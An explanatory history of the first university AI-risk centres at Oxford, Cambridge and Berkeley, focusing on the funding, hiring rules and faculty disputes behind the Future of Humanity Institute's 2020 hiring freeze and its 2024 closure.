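# What became of the first university centres for AI risk: FHI, CSER, CFI and CHAI

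## Which centres were these, and what did each depend on?

Between 2005 and 2016, academics set up the first four university centres to study AI risk: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. FHI and CSER studied AI as one of several sources of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. CHAI worked on AI safety, which is research on keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. CFI had the widest brief on AI, covering its opportunities as well as its dangers.

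Of the four centres, only FHI, at Oxford, has closed. It shut on 16 April 2024, some months after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, according to FHI's closing statement. CSER and CFI are now two of the three centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. CSER still studies risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and CFI works on the nature, ethics and impact of AI. CHAI continues at Berkeley under its original name.

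### Founding and take-off

Most of the public record of FHI comes from its own people. Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) gives the fullest account. Sandberg joined FHI in January 2006, stayed to the end, and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. Tom Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a chapter of a book about people who work on catastrophic risks, relies heavily on interviews with FHI staff.

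Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy by 2003. In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million, which Ough says was the largest gift the university had then received. A small part of it started FHI and was enough to fund a few people for three years. FHI's share came through what is now the Oxford Martin School and, with extensions, reached £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, its director. They mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union was paying for a project on it. Sandberg admits that some research in those years was done "just to pay the bills".

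FHI was founded in 2005 but took nearly a decade to become the AI-risk centre that people remember. Its turn to AI was somewhat accidental. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller on the dangers of machines far more capable than people. Meanwhile, FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011 and took on two technical AI-safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. In 2015 FHI researchers won $1.8 million in the first grant round of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme technological risks, and still larger grants came after 2016. Just before the pandemic FHI had around 40 staff.

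The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had a similar lag for a different reason. Its founders announced it in November 2012 without premises or long-term funding. According to *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021), published by the centre, the philosopher Huw Price and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn met in the back of a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011, then joined forces with the astronomer Martin Rees. Tallinn later said that the three founders had three different centres in mind: one with strong links to the British government, one that would raise the topic's profile in the world, and one that would do "hardcore" academic research. In 2013 Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to house CSER, and a seed gift from Tallinn paid for lectures, grant-writing and part of a manager's time.

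The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) got its first researchers only in 2015. That March it advertised for up to four postdocs in *New research vacancies at CSER* (2015), and in October the University of Cambridge (2015) announced four more posts. The October posts were part of a three-year project on "extreme technological risk", which included nuclear power, bioengineering and geoengineering as well as AI. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the project.

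CFI grew out of CSER but, unlike CSER, was well funded from the start. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) announced a grant of £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder. Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, had developed the proposal there. Price was to lead the centre, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. CFI opened in October 2016. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* lists its first projects, which included work on the value alignment problem (how to get an AI system to pursue what people actually want), the regulation of autonomous weapons, and whether an AI could be a person.

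UC Berkeley launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) on 29 August 2016, the date on the centre's announcement, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Its founder, Stuart Russell, is co-author of the standard AI textbook. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, which gave about $5.6 million over five years. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, was the largest funder of AI-risk research in this period. It understood that Russell would not announce such a centre without substantial new money (Open Philanthropy, 2016). CHAI had the narrowest subject of the four centres from the start. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) describes that subject as value alignment, meaning methods by which AI systems and robots learn what a person really wants instead of relying on instructions fixed in advance, as older methods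 did.

| Centre | Founders | Host unit | First main funder | Length of first funding | Subject at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI (2005) | Nick Bostrom | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford, with the Oxford Martin School as parent organisation | James Martin | 3 years, later extended | Human enhancement, catastrophic risks, how to reason about both |
| CSER (2012) | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | CRASSH, Cambridge | Tallinn (seed gift), then Templeton World Charity Foundation | 3 years (Templeton) | Extreme risks from technology, AI among them |
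| CFI (2016) | Huw Price and Zoubin Ghahramani, on a proposal from CSER | University of Cambridge, with support from CRASSH | Leverhulme Trust | 10 years | Opportunities and challenges of AI, near and long term |
| CHAI (2016) | Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | 5 years | Value alignment |

The same few people held roles at several of the centres. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran research programmes at FHI, became CSER's executive director and then helped to plan CFI, according to BBVA OpenMind's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. Price was academic director of both Cambridge centres. Bostrom led CFI's Oxford group while running FHI, and Russell led its Berkeley group while running CHAI. Russell had also given the keynote at a conference that FHI hosted in 2013. Oxford and Cambridge also shared the Strategic AI Research Centre, with funding from the Future of Life Institute.

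The centres also shared donors. Before CHAI opened, Russell was already due about $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust over ten years, and $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute. The four centres were therefore never independent, which makes their later divergence more interesting, because a small group with common ideas and backers had placed its work with three different employers.

### How a university hosts a centre that donors pay for

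A university research centre usually doesn't employ its own staff. At the University of Cambridge, researchers work in departments, faculties, centres and institutes, but the university itself employs them under its *Employment and Career Management Scheme*. In practice, a faculty, department or school, called the host unit, acts as the employer of a centre's staff and administers the centre's money.

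CSER's host unit was CRASSH. FHI's is less clear. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) describes the school as FHI's "parent organisation", but FHI's staff, in their closing statement, called the Faculty of Philosophy its "organizational home". The faculty is the better candidate, because its staff interviewed Sandberg for his job in 2005 and it made the decision about contracts in 2023.

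Core funding pays for a centre's general running, while a project grant can be spent only on one project. Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, calls the Leverhulme grant core funding, and CFI ran about ten projects under it. CSER's Templeton money paid for a single project with set questions.

Most researchers at such centres have fixed-term contracts, which usually end when a grant ends. One of the October 2015 posts in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* was funded until 30 September 2018 "in the first instance". The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* gives the same end date for its grant to CSER.

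None of this was unique to AI risk. Over 69% of Cambridge's research staff were on fixed-term contracts, according to a union report covered in Varsity's *Two thirds of Cambridge researchers employed on ‘precarious’ temporary contracts*, so a short contract didn't show that a university disliked a centre. FHI's leaders liked contracts of two or three years because they could take a chance on unusual people without having to dismiss them later, which Sandberg considers practically impossible at Oxford. He guesses that about 30% of those hired were offered an extension.

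An established post, by contrast, is a permanent academic position that the university itself undertakes to fund. The University of Cambridge creates these posts by statute or ordinance, and its *Established and unestablished staff* states that their funding is "secure for the tenure of the person appointed". An open-ended contract falls between the two. The university's workforce policy (University of Cambridge, 2022) defines it as a contract with no end date that the employer can terminate on notice.

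A centre is in a stronger position when its director holds a permanent chair, because a professor with one keeps a job and a say in the university after the grants stop. Price held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge while he directed CSER and CFI. Stuart Russell was a professor of computer science at Berkeley with a named chair in engineering. The seven co-investigators and collaborators in CHAI's launch grant were all professors of some rank at Berkeley, Cornell or Michigan, so the grant supported people who already had posts. Bostrom started FHI in a weaker position, as a postdoctoral fellow with three years of money for the institute.

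### One grant, from promise to salary

Suppose a foundation promises £600,000 to a centre inside an Oxford faculty to pay two AI risk researchers for three years. The foundation can change its mind until it signs.

Next the university has to accept the money. Oxford's guidelines, which one of its colleges, Christ Church, adopted in 2020 as its *Ethical Gift Giving Policy*, require potential funding to be assessed against set criteria. In its charter for donors, Oxford also undertakes to turn down gifts whose conditions would compromise academic freedom, so it would presumably refuse money from a foundation that wanted to dictate the researchers' conclusions. The university can also delay accepting a gift. Its *Policy Governing Gifts from Families of Current and Prospective students*, for instance, allows a central committee to recommend postponement.

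A centre does not receive a grant as soon as the university accepts it, because the faculty runs the account. One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit for the work involved at this stage, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. Sandberg says that is how much work it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. He is criticising the faculty, and one grant is not an average, but in his account the delay came after everyone outside the faculty had agreed.

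Even with a donor's money, the centre needs the faculty's permission to advertise the two jobs. From 2020, FHI's faculty stopped the institute from hiring altogether. If the posts are advertised, a panel chooses between the candidates. FHI's panels included faculty members from outside the institute, and Sandberg says the need to satisfy them limited whom it could hire in the early years.

Finally the department issues a contract. The University of Oxford's *Managing and ending fixed-term contracts* requires the covering letter to give at least one of six permitted reasons for the time limit, one of which is dependence on an external research grant. The researcher can then start work and be paid. Before this point, the foundation and the central university each had a chance to stop the grant, and the faculty had several (the account, the permission to advertise and the panel). The director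 could put pressure on all three bodies but had no power to overrule them.

At least four months before the three-year contract ends, the department and the researcher's line manager should consider alternatives to letting it expire, such as an extension or an open-ended contract on external money. If they find none, the department warns the researcher at least three months before the end date and confirms the expiry in writing one month before. New funding from the foundation helps, but it does not oblige the department to renew. Oxford's rules allow a grant-funded post to end either because no further money is available or because the project has ended.

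## How did FHI and Oxford's philosophy faculty fall out?

FHI and the Faculty of Philosophy fell out gradually, in large part because FHI's funding grew. As large, flexible donations replaced small academic grants, FHI became an institute of about 40 people, most of them not philosophers, but the faculty still controlled FHI's hiring and accounts. FHI's leaders also handled the relationship badly, as some of their colleagues have since said.

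Almost all the evidence, including the harshest criticism of FHI, comes from people who worked there. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), by the journalist Tom Ough, reports that Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to be interviewed. The university answered Ough's detailed questions with the general statement it had already issued about the closure. The faculty's objections therefore have to be reconstructed from what FHI staff remember of them.

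### How the money changed

FHI's main sources of money before 2020, apart from the European Union's enhancement project and the Future of Life Institute's grants, were these:

| Funder | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | Founding grant and extensions |
| Oxford Martin School | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change and its effects on society |
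| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Donations |
| European Research Council | Awarded 2015 | €2 million | How to make decisions about speculative catastrophes |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million | Reserves and junior staff |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.4 million | Three years of expansion |

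Sandberg calculates that the Oxford Martin School provided 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016, and that Amlin and private donors provided 20% each. Those shares add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out the European grants and the Future of Life Institute's money. The funding they cover totals a little over £4 million, or less than £400,000 a year.

With so little money, FHI had to do work that other academics would recognise. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, with another 32 in preparation, as well as 43 articles and book chapters. Sandberg says the researchers felt strongly constrained to write this way. He also quotes a comment from the time in which FHI blamed its lack of focus on a lack of unrestricted funds. FHI had to seek academic grants, which then required it to work on less important problems.

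The insurer Amlin, for example, wanted to know whether the industry's reliance on the same few imperfect models of catastrophe could produce something like the financial crisis of 2007–8. FHI helped to develop a scoring system for that risk, which it finished in 2015. Sandberg thinks this was the first time Oxford's philosophy department had collaborated with industry. He considers the work useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which later handed it to another Oxford institute.

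The European Research Council's grant was much closer to FHI's interests. The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) announced it that August. The project sought a better guide to decisions than the precautionary principle, roughly the idea of holding back from a technology until scientists understand its risks. According to the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the principle calls for further research, but some of that research could itself cause a catastrophe. One example is experiments that make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. The award was still a conventional academic grant, won by a named professor for a defined project.

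Open Philanthropy's money came with far fewer conditions on the research. When Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended its grant of £1.6 million, FHI's income was about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants that were hard to predict. FHI planned to add £1 million of the new money to its unrestricted reserves, which stood at about £327,000. This would let it offer jobs without waiting to hear about a grant and keep researchers on between grants. When FHI announced the money, it said it would depend less on large academic grants and could hire more flexibly.

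The 2018 award was much larger. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* records a series of awards worth up to £13,428,434 over three years, or about £4.5 million a year. The largest parts were for a training programme for young researchers and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. FHI put the total at £13.3 million and called it the largest donation in the faculty's history.

But only £6 million of the donation was committed up front, and the rest depended on hiring. FHI could recruit only through the faculty, so it could now lose grant money as well as time if appointments were slow. Much of the money was still unspent when FHI closed. Sandberg blames this on the faculty's limited capacity for hiring and the freeze it began in 2020.

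### An institute that no longer resembled its faculty

After *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, FHI's income paid for new teams. According to Sandberg, staff could set up their own groups with wide autonomy. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to start the Governance of AI Program, which eventually became FHI's largest team. Another group worked on biological risks. In 2018 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt launched the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute. That same year FHI began to fund doctoral students from across Oxford, in subjects including law, clinical medicine and zoology.

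By October 2019 FHI's offices were so full that visitors worked in the main meeting rooms. Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it, attracted more attention and funding, and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. He gives no headcount for the faculty, so the size comparison is hard to check, but the list of programmes shows the mix of subjects. FHI was in the philosophy faculty largely because Bostrom was already working there. A new institute with the same staff in 2019 would have had no obvious reason to join a philosophy faculty.

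Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI had produced plenty of journal papers in its early years, so the gap was either absent or much narrower then. It widened once donors stopped asking for conventional publications. Bostrom saw this as freedom for his researchers, but it also meant that FHI produced less of the work the faculty valued.

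Teaching was another difference. In Bostrom's caricature, the faculty appoints someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retires 40 years later, appoints someone else to teach ancient philosophy. FHI's researchers had no teaching duties, and the institute changed its subjects every few years. The caricature is unfair, but it helps explain why the two groups thought so differently about hiring. A faculty that may employ a lecturer for decades has good reason to hire slowly and carefully, but a researcher on a two-year contract loses a sizeable share of the job to a delay of several months.

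The claim that the philosophers looked down on FHI has less support. Ough's source is an academic in a different department, who had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". One former FHI member wondered whether they were jealous of its success. Neither remark is good evidence of what the philosophers thought.

### What they argued about

Most of the serious disputes were about hiring, and not only about the appointment panels. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to hire a senior person whose home discipline belonged to another faculty, which seriously limited FHI because it wanted computer scientists and biologists. He also says FHI could not hire people without a conventional academic background, typically a postdoctoral post at an elite university, and that this sometimes prevented it from hiring people from under-represented groups.

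*The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), which includes a chapter on FHI, reports two further complaints. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that the institute had once lost a new hire because the faculty was slow. Bostrom complained about university salary rules. He recalled a Yale Law School graduate who first came as an unpaid intern, to do chores such as putting paper in the coffee machine, and later became a junior administrator at FHI for what Bostrom called "next to nothing".

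Administering money was another source of friction, as with the small grant that took 308 emails. Bostrom also wanted to hold conferences and work with companies and non-profits without taking every arrangement through the university.

The faculty and the university had complaints of their own, mostly about small things. Ough reports that staff got into trouble for using Gmail instead of the university's Outlook accounts and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty paying the monthly charges. Somebody in the faculty's office had to deal with each of these problems, and staff there were probably less willing to hurry when FHI wanted a favour.

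FHI staff may have found delay harder to bear than most academics do because of what some of them believed. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom had argued that the future could contain so much happiness that any delay in reaching it would be an enormous loss. Ough suggests that anyone who takes this argument seriously could regard inefficiency as a profound wrong. This is a plausible reading of the mood at FHI, but he doesn't quote anyone there who put it that way, and 308 emails could annoy most people whatever they believed about the future.

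### Two accounts of the breakdown

Several FHI staff told Ough that relations got worse after Timpson became chair in 2018. Bostrom would not discuss individuals, but he described the new rules and procedures of 2019 and 2020 as "instituted to throw sand into the gears". He now wishes he had closed the institute himself in one of those years. On this account, the faculty was obstructing FHI on purpose, and the 2020 freeze was part of that obstruction.

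The timing fits this account, but FHI's growth could also explain the change. The £13.3 million award and the Research Scholars Programme came in the same year as the new chair. FHI was about to ask for far more appointments, contracts and payments than ever before, and any chair would have had to decide how much of this work the faculty's office could take on. New procedures are a normal response to such growth, and to people inside FHI they would have looked much the same as obstruction. Without Timpson's account or internal faculty papers, it is impossible to say how much of the change was personal.

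Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI for four years from 2011 in the job that dealt most directly with the faculty, gives a very different account. In a comment that Ough quotes, he wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his view, most of the disputes had little or nothing to do with intellectual independence.

When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived, people at FHI saw the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything they tried to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh made a point of getting to know him, and the two then met monthly to discuss FHI's plans. Nearly everything FHI wanted turned out to be possible, though FHI sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell somebody who needed to know. Skipping these steps had created a lot of extra work for the administrator. Once FHI stopped doing so, he regularly worked overtime to help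 it meet deadlines, and one Easter Monday he helped with a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

Ó hÉigeartaigh puts much of the blame on Bostrom, whom he remembers as stubborn about many things, including fonts, expensive cups and procedures that would not have affected anyone's research. He also thinks FHI praised its administrators for working absurd hours when it should have fixed whatever made those hours necessary. He believes Oxford also behaved very badly at points, though not much worse than one should expect from a very old institution with more than 10,000 employees. He points out that Bostrom had chosen to work there.

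Ó hÉigeartaigh put years of work into this relationship and admits that his frustration may colour his judgement. A later FHI administrator who also dealt with the faculty blames Oxford more than he does, and credits him with helping to keep the institute alive. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account is still the most useful testimony about these years because it describes something like an experiment. In 2011 FHI changed how it dealt with the faculty, while the rules and the official in charge stayed the same, and most of the trouble went away.

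The experiment with monthly meetings took place when FHI was still small. Ó hÉigeartaigh left before the Open Philanthropy grants, the rapid growth and the new chair, and he expects that by then the resentment was too entrenched for such meetings to have the same effect. So his account and the one that FHI's later staff gave Ough don't really contradict each other. FHI could have wasted the faculty's goodwill in the early 2010s, so that none was left by 2019.

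Sandberg's report is otherwise severe on the faculty, but he concedes much of this. In a section called "Where we failed", he writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to keep a stable relationship with its host. He says it made serious missteps several times with other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take its messages. He advises any successor to find friendly people inside the university who can act as translators. He also admits that FHI's structure, which was informal when the institute was small, did not adapt well enough as it grew.

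He returns to the question of size in a more personal reflection in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, comparing FHI to a colourful fish that "grew too big for its hole". The fish then either became vulnerable to predators or had to enlarge the hole and upset the neighbours. He concludes that a growing organisation also has to expand its relationships with the people around it.

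Bostrom was the person best placed to do that, and by all accounts he spent little time on it. Open Philanthropy had expressed a similar reservation about his work inside the institute in 2017, noting that he offered relatively limited guidance to junior researchers. It thought he had chosen this deliberately, and not necessarily unreasonably, since it believed that much of FHI's most important work was his own. Staff rarely disturbed him. Tanya Singh, who was at times his executive assistant, told Ough that she knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years.

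Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI who now criticises its work, is much less forgiving. She told Ough that Bostrom was an autocratic leader who overrode signs that something was wrong. Stubbornness may be a good quality in a philosopher, she said, but it is a poor one in the head of an institute that has to navigate politics. She agrees on this point with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who very much wanted the institute to succeed, although she also thinks that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality.

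### Which frictions could FHI have avoided?

FHI could easily have avoided the petty disputes. Using Outlook, filling in risk assessments and cancelling a SIM card would have taken little effort and would not have affected its research. Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings suggest that many larger disputes in the early 2010s were also easy to avoid, since FHI often got what it wanted in those years once it asked in the right way.

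The limits on hiring were harder to escape. Bostrom could not change Oxford's pay scales, and better relations would not have made a philosophy faculty a natural employer for senior biologists. FHI and the faculty also disagreed about what counted as good work. FHI could have narrowed that difference by writing more journal papers, but it would have given up some of the freedom its donors were paying for. People who knew the institute still disagree about whether that would have been worthwhile.

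The university's procedures for grants were slow whatever FHI did, but slow procedures alone hardly explain 308 emails for one small grant. Either the faculty's office was badly overloaded, or by then people there saw little reason to help. Ó hÉigeartaigh's experience suggests that FHI could have done something about both problems by making less work for the office and staying on good terms with its staff.

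The Global Priorities Institute, another young institute in the same faculty, is a rough comparison. It also studied very large questions about the future, and one of the founders of effective altruism worked there. Ough notes that it had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, at least up to November 2024, and describes it as less zany than FHI and "more academically legible". So the faculty could tolerate that general kind of subject and researcher. But the comparison can't show whether the faculty objected more to FHI's unconventional output or to its poor manners, because the Global Priorities Institute seems to have been more conventional in general.

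Growth probably mattered more than any single rule. A small FHI could rely on one diplomatic administrator and a helpful official. Once it had 40 staff and a grant that depended on hiring, it needed a formal agreement about who would process its appointments and how quickly or, failing that, a different host. The best time to arrange either was probably 2018, when FHI had just brought the faculty the largest donation in its history and was in a strong position to negotiate. The sources on FHI mention no such agreement, and the discussions of a new home that Ough describes took place in the institute's later, more difficult years.

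FHI's staff saw the danger. In 2019, according to Ough, they held a brainstorming session about existential risks to FHI itself. They added ideas to a shared document, which apparently remained private, and voted on them. Many people suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. Another suggestion, with ten votes, was that too much of FHI's research ended up in private Google documents where nobody else would read it.

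## What did the freeze do to FHI between 2020 and 2023?

The freeze prevented FHI from replacing people when their contracts ended, so the institute shrank while it still had money. By June 2022 it had no more staff than in 2017. FHI's leaders spent these years asking for exceptions, a few of which they won, and looking for a new host for the institute, which they never found.

### What Oxford stopped, and when

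The freeze covered both hiring and fundraising. Sandberg writes that the Faculty of Philosophy imposed it "starting in 2020". Ough dates the stop on hiring to late 2020 and attributes it to the university. He adds that it came as a shock to FHI, but some of the staff had named a hiring freeze as a threat to the institute the year before.

The two dates are compatible if the restrictions arrived in stages, and Ough mentions several measures. A researcher who joined FHI in October 2021 remembers getting the job offer in late 2020, and recalls that the Research Scholars Programme tried and failed to recruit a new group in January 2021. That fits Ough's date for the stop on hiring. FHI's appointments all went through the faculty, so the faculty must at least have applied the freeze, whether or not anyone above it had asked for one.

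According to Ough, the freeze thawed "every now and then on a negotiated basis", but he doesn't say which posts FHI gained this way or what it offered in return. There may have been exceptions to the stop on fundraising too. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's early-career programmes, to be paid through the university. Either Oxford made an exception for this money or some of it never arrived, but Open Philanthropy's record of the grant shows only the recommendation.

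No public document gives the faculty's reasons. When Oxford closed FHI, it sent a short statement to the philosophy blog Daily Nous, which *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024* reproduces. In it, Oxford thanked the research team but did not mention the freeze. The researcher who joined in 2021 recalls a formal faculty review of FHI in early 2022 but never heard the result.

Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the measures were meant to throttle FHI's work. An overloaded faculty office might also have stopped FHI's appointments and new grants to cope with its workload. Both explanations could be true, because an overloaded office is more likely to cut off a centre it dislikes.

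The pandemic is a weaker explanation. It could account for a pause in 2020 but not for a freeze still in force two years later, and it should have affected FHI's neighbours too. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* records a grant of £2,391,333 over four years to that institute in June 2021, also through Oxford and on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The Global Priorities Institute was in the same faculty and, by the 2021 recruit's account, went on hiring, so the faculty's problem was with FHI in particular.

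### How an institute with money runs out of people

FHI's short contracts made it unusually vulnerable to a hiring freeze. A department of permanent lecturers that can't hire for two years loses only those who retire or resign. Most FHI jobs ended on a set date, so the institute had to keep recruiting to maintain its size.

A hiring freeze can quickly shrink an institute whose staff are on fixed-term contracts, even if it dismisses nobody and has plenty of money. As a rough illustration, suppose that 40 people, about the number FHI had at its peak, hold two-year contracts with end dates spread evenly over time. Twenty contracts end each year. If FHI extends 30% of them, which is Sandberg's guess for the share of people offered an extension, six people stay and 14 leave. If FHI can't replace those who leave, it has 26 people after one year and 12 after two. With three-year contracts, it still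 falls to about 21 people in two years.

FHI did not follow this model exactly. A few senior researchers stayed for well over a decade, other people left before their contracts ended, and the governance team, FHI's largest, left as a group in 2021. Ough reports, without giving a number, that the headcount when Tanya Singh left in June 2022 was the same as when she arrived in 2017. That was before the £13.3 million award, the Research Scholars Programme and the doctoral scholarships, so FHI had in effect lost all the growth that the award paid for. If the hiring freeze began in late 2020, this happened in less than two years.

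A freeze like this removes junior people first. The scholars stayed only two years, so without new recruits their programme would have emptied by itself. Sandberg says FHI eventually lost lead researchers as well, but "especially the promising and diverse cohort of junior researchers". Those who remained had fewer colleagues to work with and more reason to leave. The October 2021 recruit had been running a regular online biosecurity seminar, but went part-time after about three months to work for an organisation with more concrete projects, and the seminar then stopped. When the recruit's line manager left in mid-2022, nobody took over.

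FHI also lost the people who might have negotiated exceptions to the freeze. Singh sometimes worked 22-hour days before she left. The faculty then seconded a part-time administrator who worked only a fraction of her hours. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that "it felt like FHI was dying a slow death".

Research continued during the freeze. FHI helped write a 2021 report on the United Kingdom's resilience to extreme risks and started a programme on the possible sentience of AI systems. Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord kept a weekly discussion going. The remaining researchers were free to choose what they worked on, but they could not build teams around their work.

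### How much money did FHI leave unspent?

Sandberg says that "a large part" of the £13.3 million remained unspent but gives no figure. After the closure, a commenter on an online forum estimated that FHI had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020. The commenter cited only Sandberg's sentence, not FHI's accounts.

The £10 million figure looks too high because only the first £6 million of Open Philanthropy's grant was unconditional, as Oxford University's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* confirms.

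Open Philanthropy revised the amount five times, most recently in January 2021, and lists $12,250,810 as committed. That is roughly £9–10 million, depending on the exchange rate, out of a possible £13.4 million. By then FHI had been paying for its expansion for more than two years, so this grant alone can't have left £10 million in the bank. FHI had other money too, including whatever remained of the 2017 grant for its reserves, so the commenter's total isn't impossible, but there is no good evidence for it.

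Some of the "unspent" money may therefore have sat in an Oxford account because the faculty would not let FHI use it to hire anyone. Another part, perhaps £4 million, may never have left Open Philanthropy, because FHI could claim it only by filling posts. Sandberg doesn't separate the two.

The freeze came at an especially bad time for the Research Scholars Programme. In May 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £1,298,023 for hiring future scholars, but within months FHI could not hire them. A larger grant for early-career programmes followed in 2021, after the scholars programme had already failed to recruit.

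Open Philanthropy also funded FHI without going through the university. It gave $400,000 for FHI's administration through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that hosts projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. It also gave the charity £1.5 million for office space that FHI shared with several other organisations.

| Purpose of Open Philanthropy's money | Date | Amount | Did FHI need to hire to use it? |
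|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion of FHI | July 2018 | Up to £13.4 million | Yes, for everything beyond the first £6 million |
| Future research scholars | May 2020 | £1.3 million | Yes |
| Early-career programmes | 2021 | $3.1 million | Largely |
| Administration | Not given | $400,000 | Not necessarily |
| Shared offices | Not given | £1.5 million | No |

During the pandemic, FHI moved to shared offices in Trajan House, on the outskirts of Oxford, where its neighbours included the Centre for Effective Altruism. FHI's rooms were full of unopened boxes for months. The university forbade its employees to use the building's nap room. A donor could rent FHI an office without the faculty's help but could not give anyone an employment contract at the university.

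### The forecasting project

FHI's pandemic work ran into a related problem. In 2020 its researchers set up the Epidemic Forecasting project, which gave officials in several governments tailored analysis and at one point had 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the project during the first wave of COVID-19, wanted to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for these forecasts, which could have warned governments about a second wave.

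Oxford never took the grant, and the expansion did not happen. Ough reports that accepting it would have been too difficult bureaucratically, not least because Kulveit wanted to use the money to hire software engineers from outside the university.

The offer probably dates from before late 2020, because Kulveit was trying to warn of a second wave that had not yet come, although Ough tells this story just after describing the freeze. If so, the university's ordinary procedures stopped the project before the hiring freeze began. Nobody can say how accurate the forecasts would have been, or whether governments would have acted on them. A philosophy paper could usually wait a few months, but forecasts of a second wave are useless once it has arrived, so this case is still the clearest example of how delay could harm FHI's work.

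### Going over the faculty's head

FHI asked Open Philanthropy to speak to Oxford's vice-chancellor, who runs the university, and argue that FHI should have more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this "did not go down well" with Oxford. He doesn't say when this happened or what the vice-chancellor replied.

The idea had some logic, because Open Philanthropy could legitimately complain that not all of its grant could be spent. But by requesting autonomy for FHI, the donor was also telling the university's leadership that the faculty was managing FHI badly. Even a sympathetic vice-chancellor would have needed the same faculty office to process FHI's contracts afterwards.

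Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. He addressed his resignation letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read the letter, describes it as gentle in tone and serious in substance. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who was reluctant to put effort into communicating with his staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university.

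Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the philosophy faculty, and FHI's staff were dismayed. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", the product of a culture of extreme openness in effective altruism. He said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

Only Bostrom gives this estimate, and he had an obvious interest in blaming the letter. The letter can't have caused the freeze, which was already months old, but it may well have made exceptions harder to get, because the faculty now had a senior insider's written statement that FHI's management was at fault. Bostrom also assumes that the leak was the problem, but Cotton-Barratt was describing a fault that the faculty had presumably already noticed. Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that Bostrom had done a great job of building FHI, and that he had written the letter in the hope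 of helping FHI improve.

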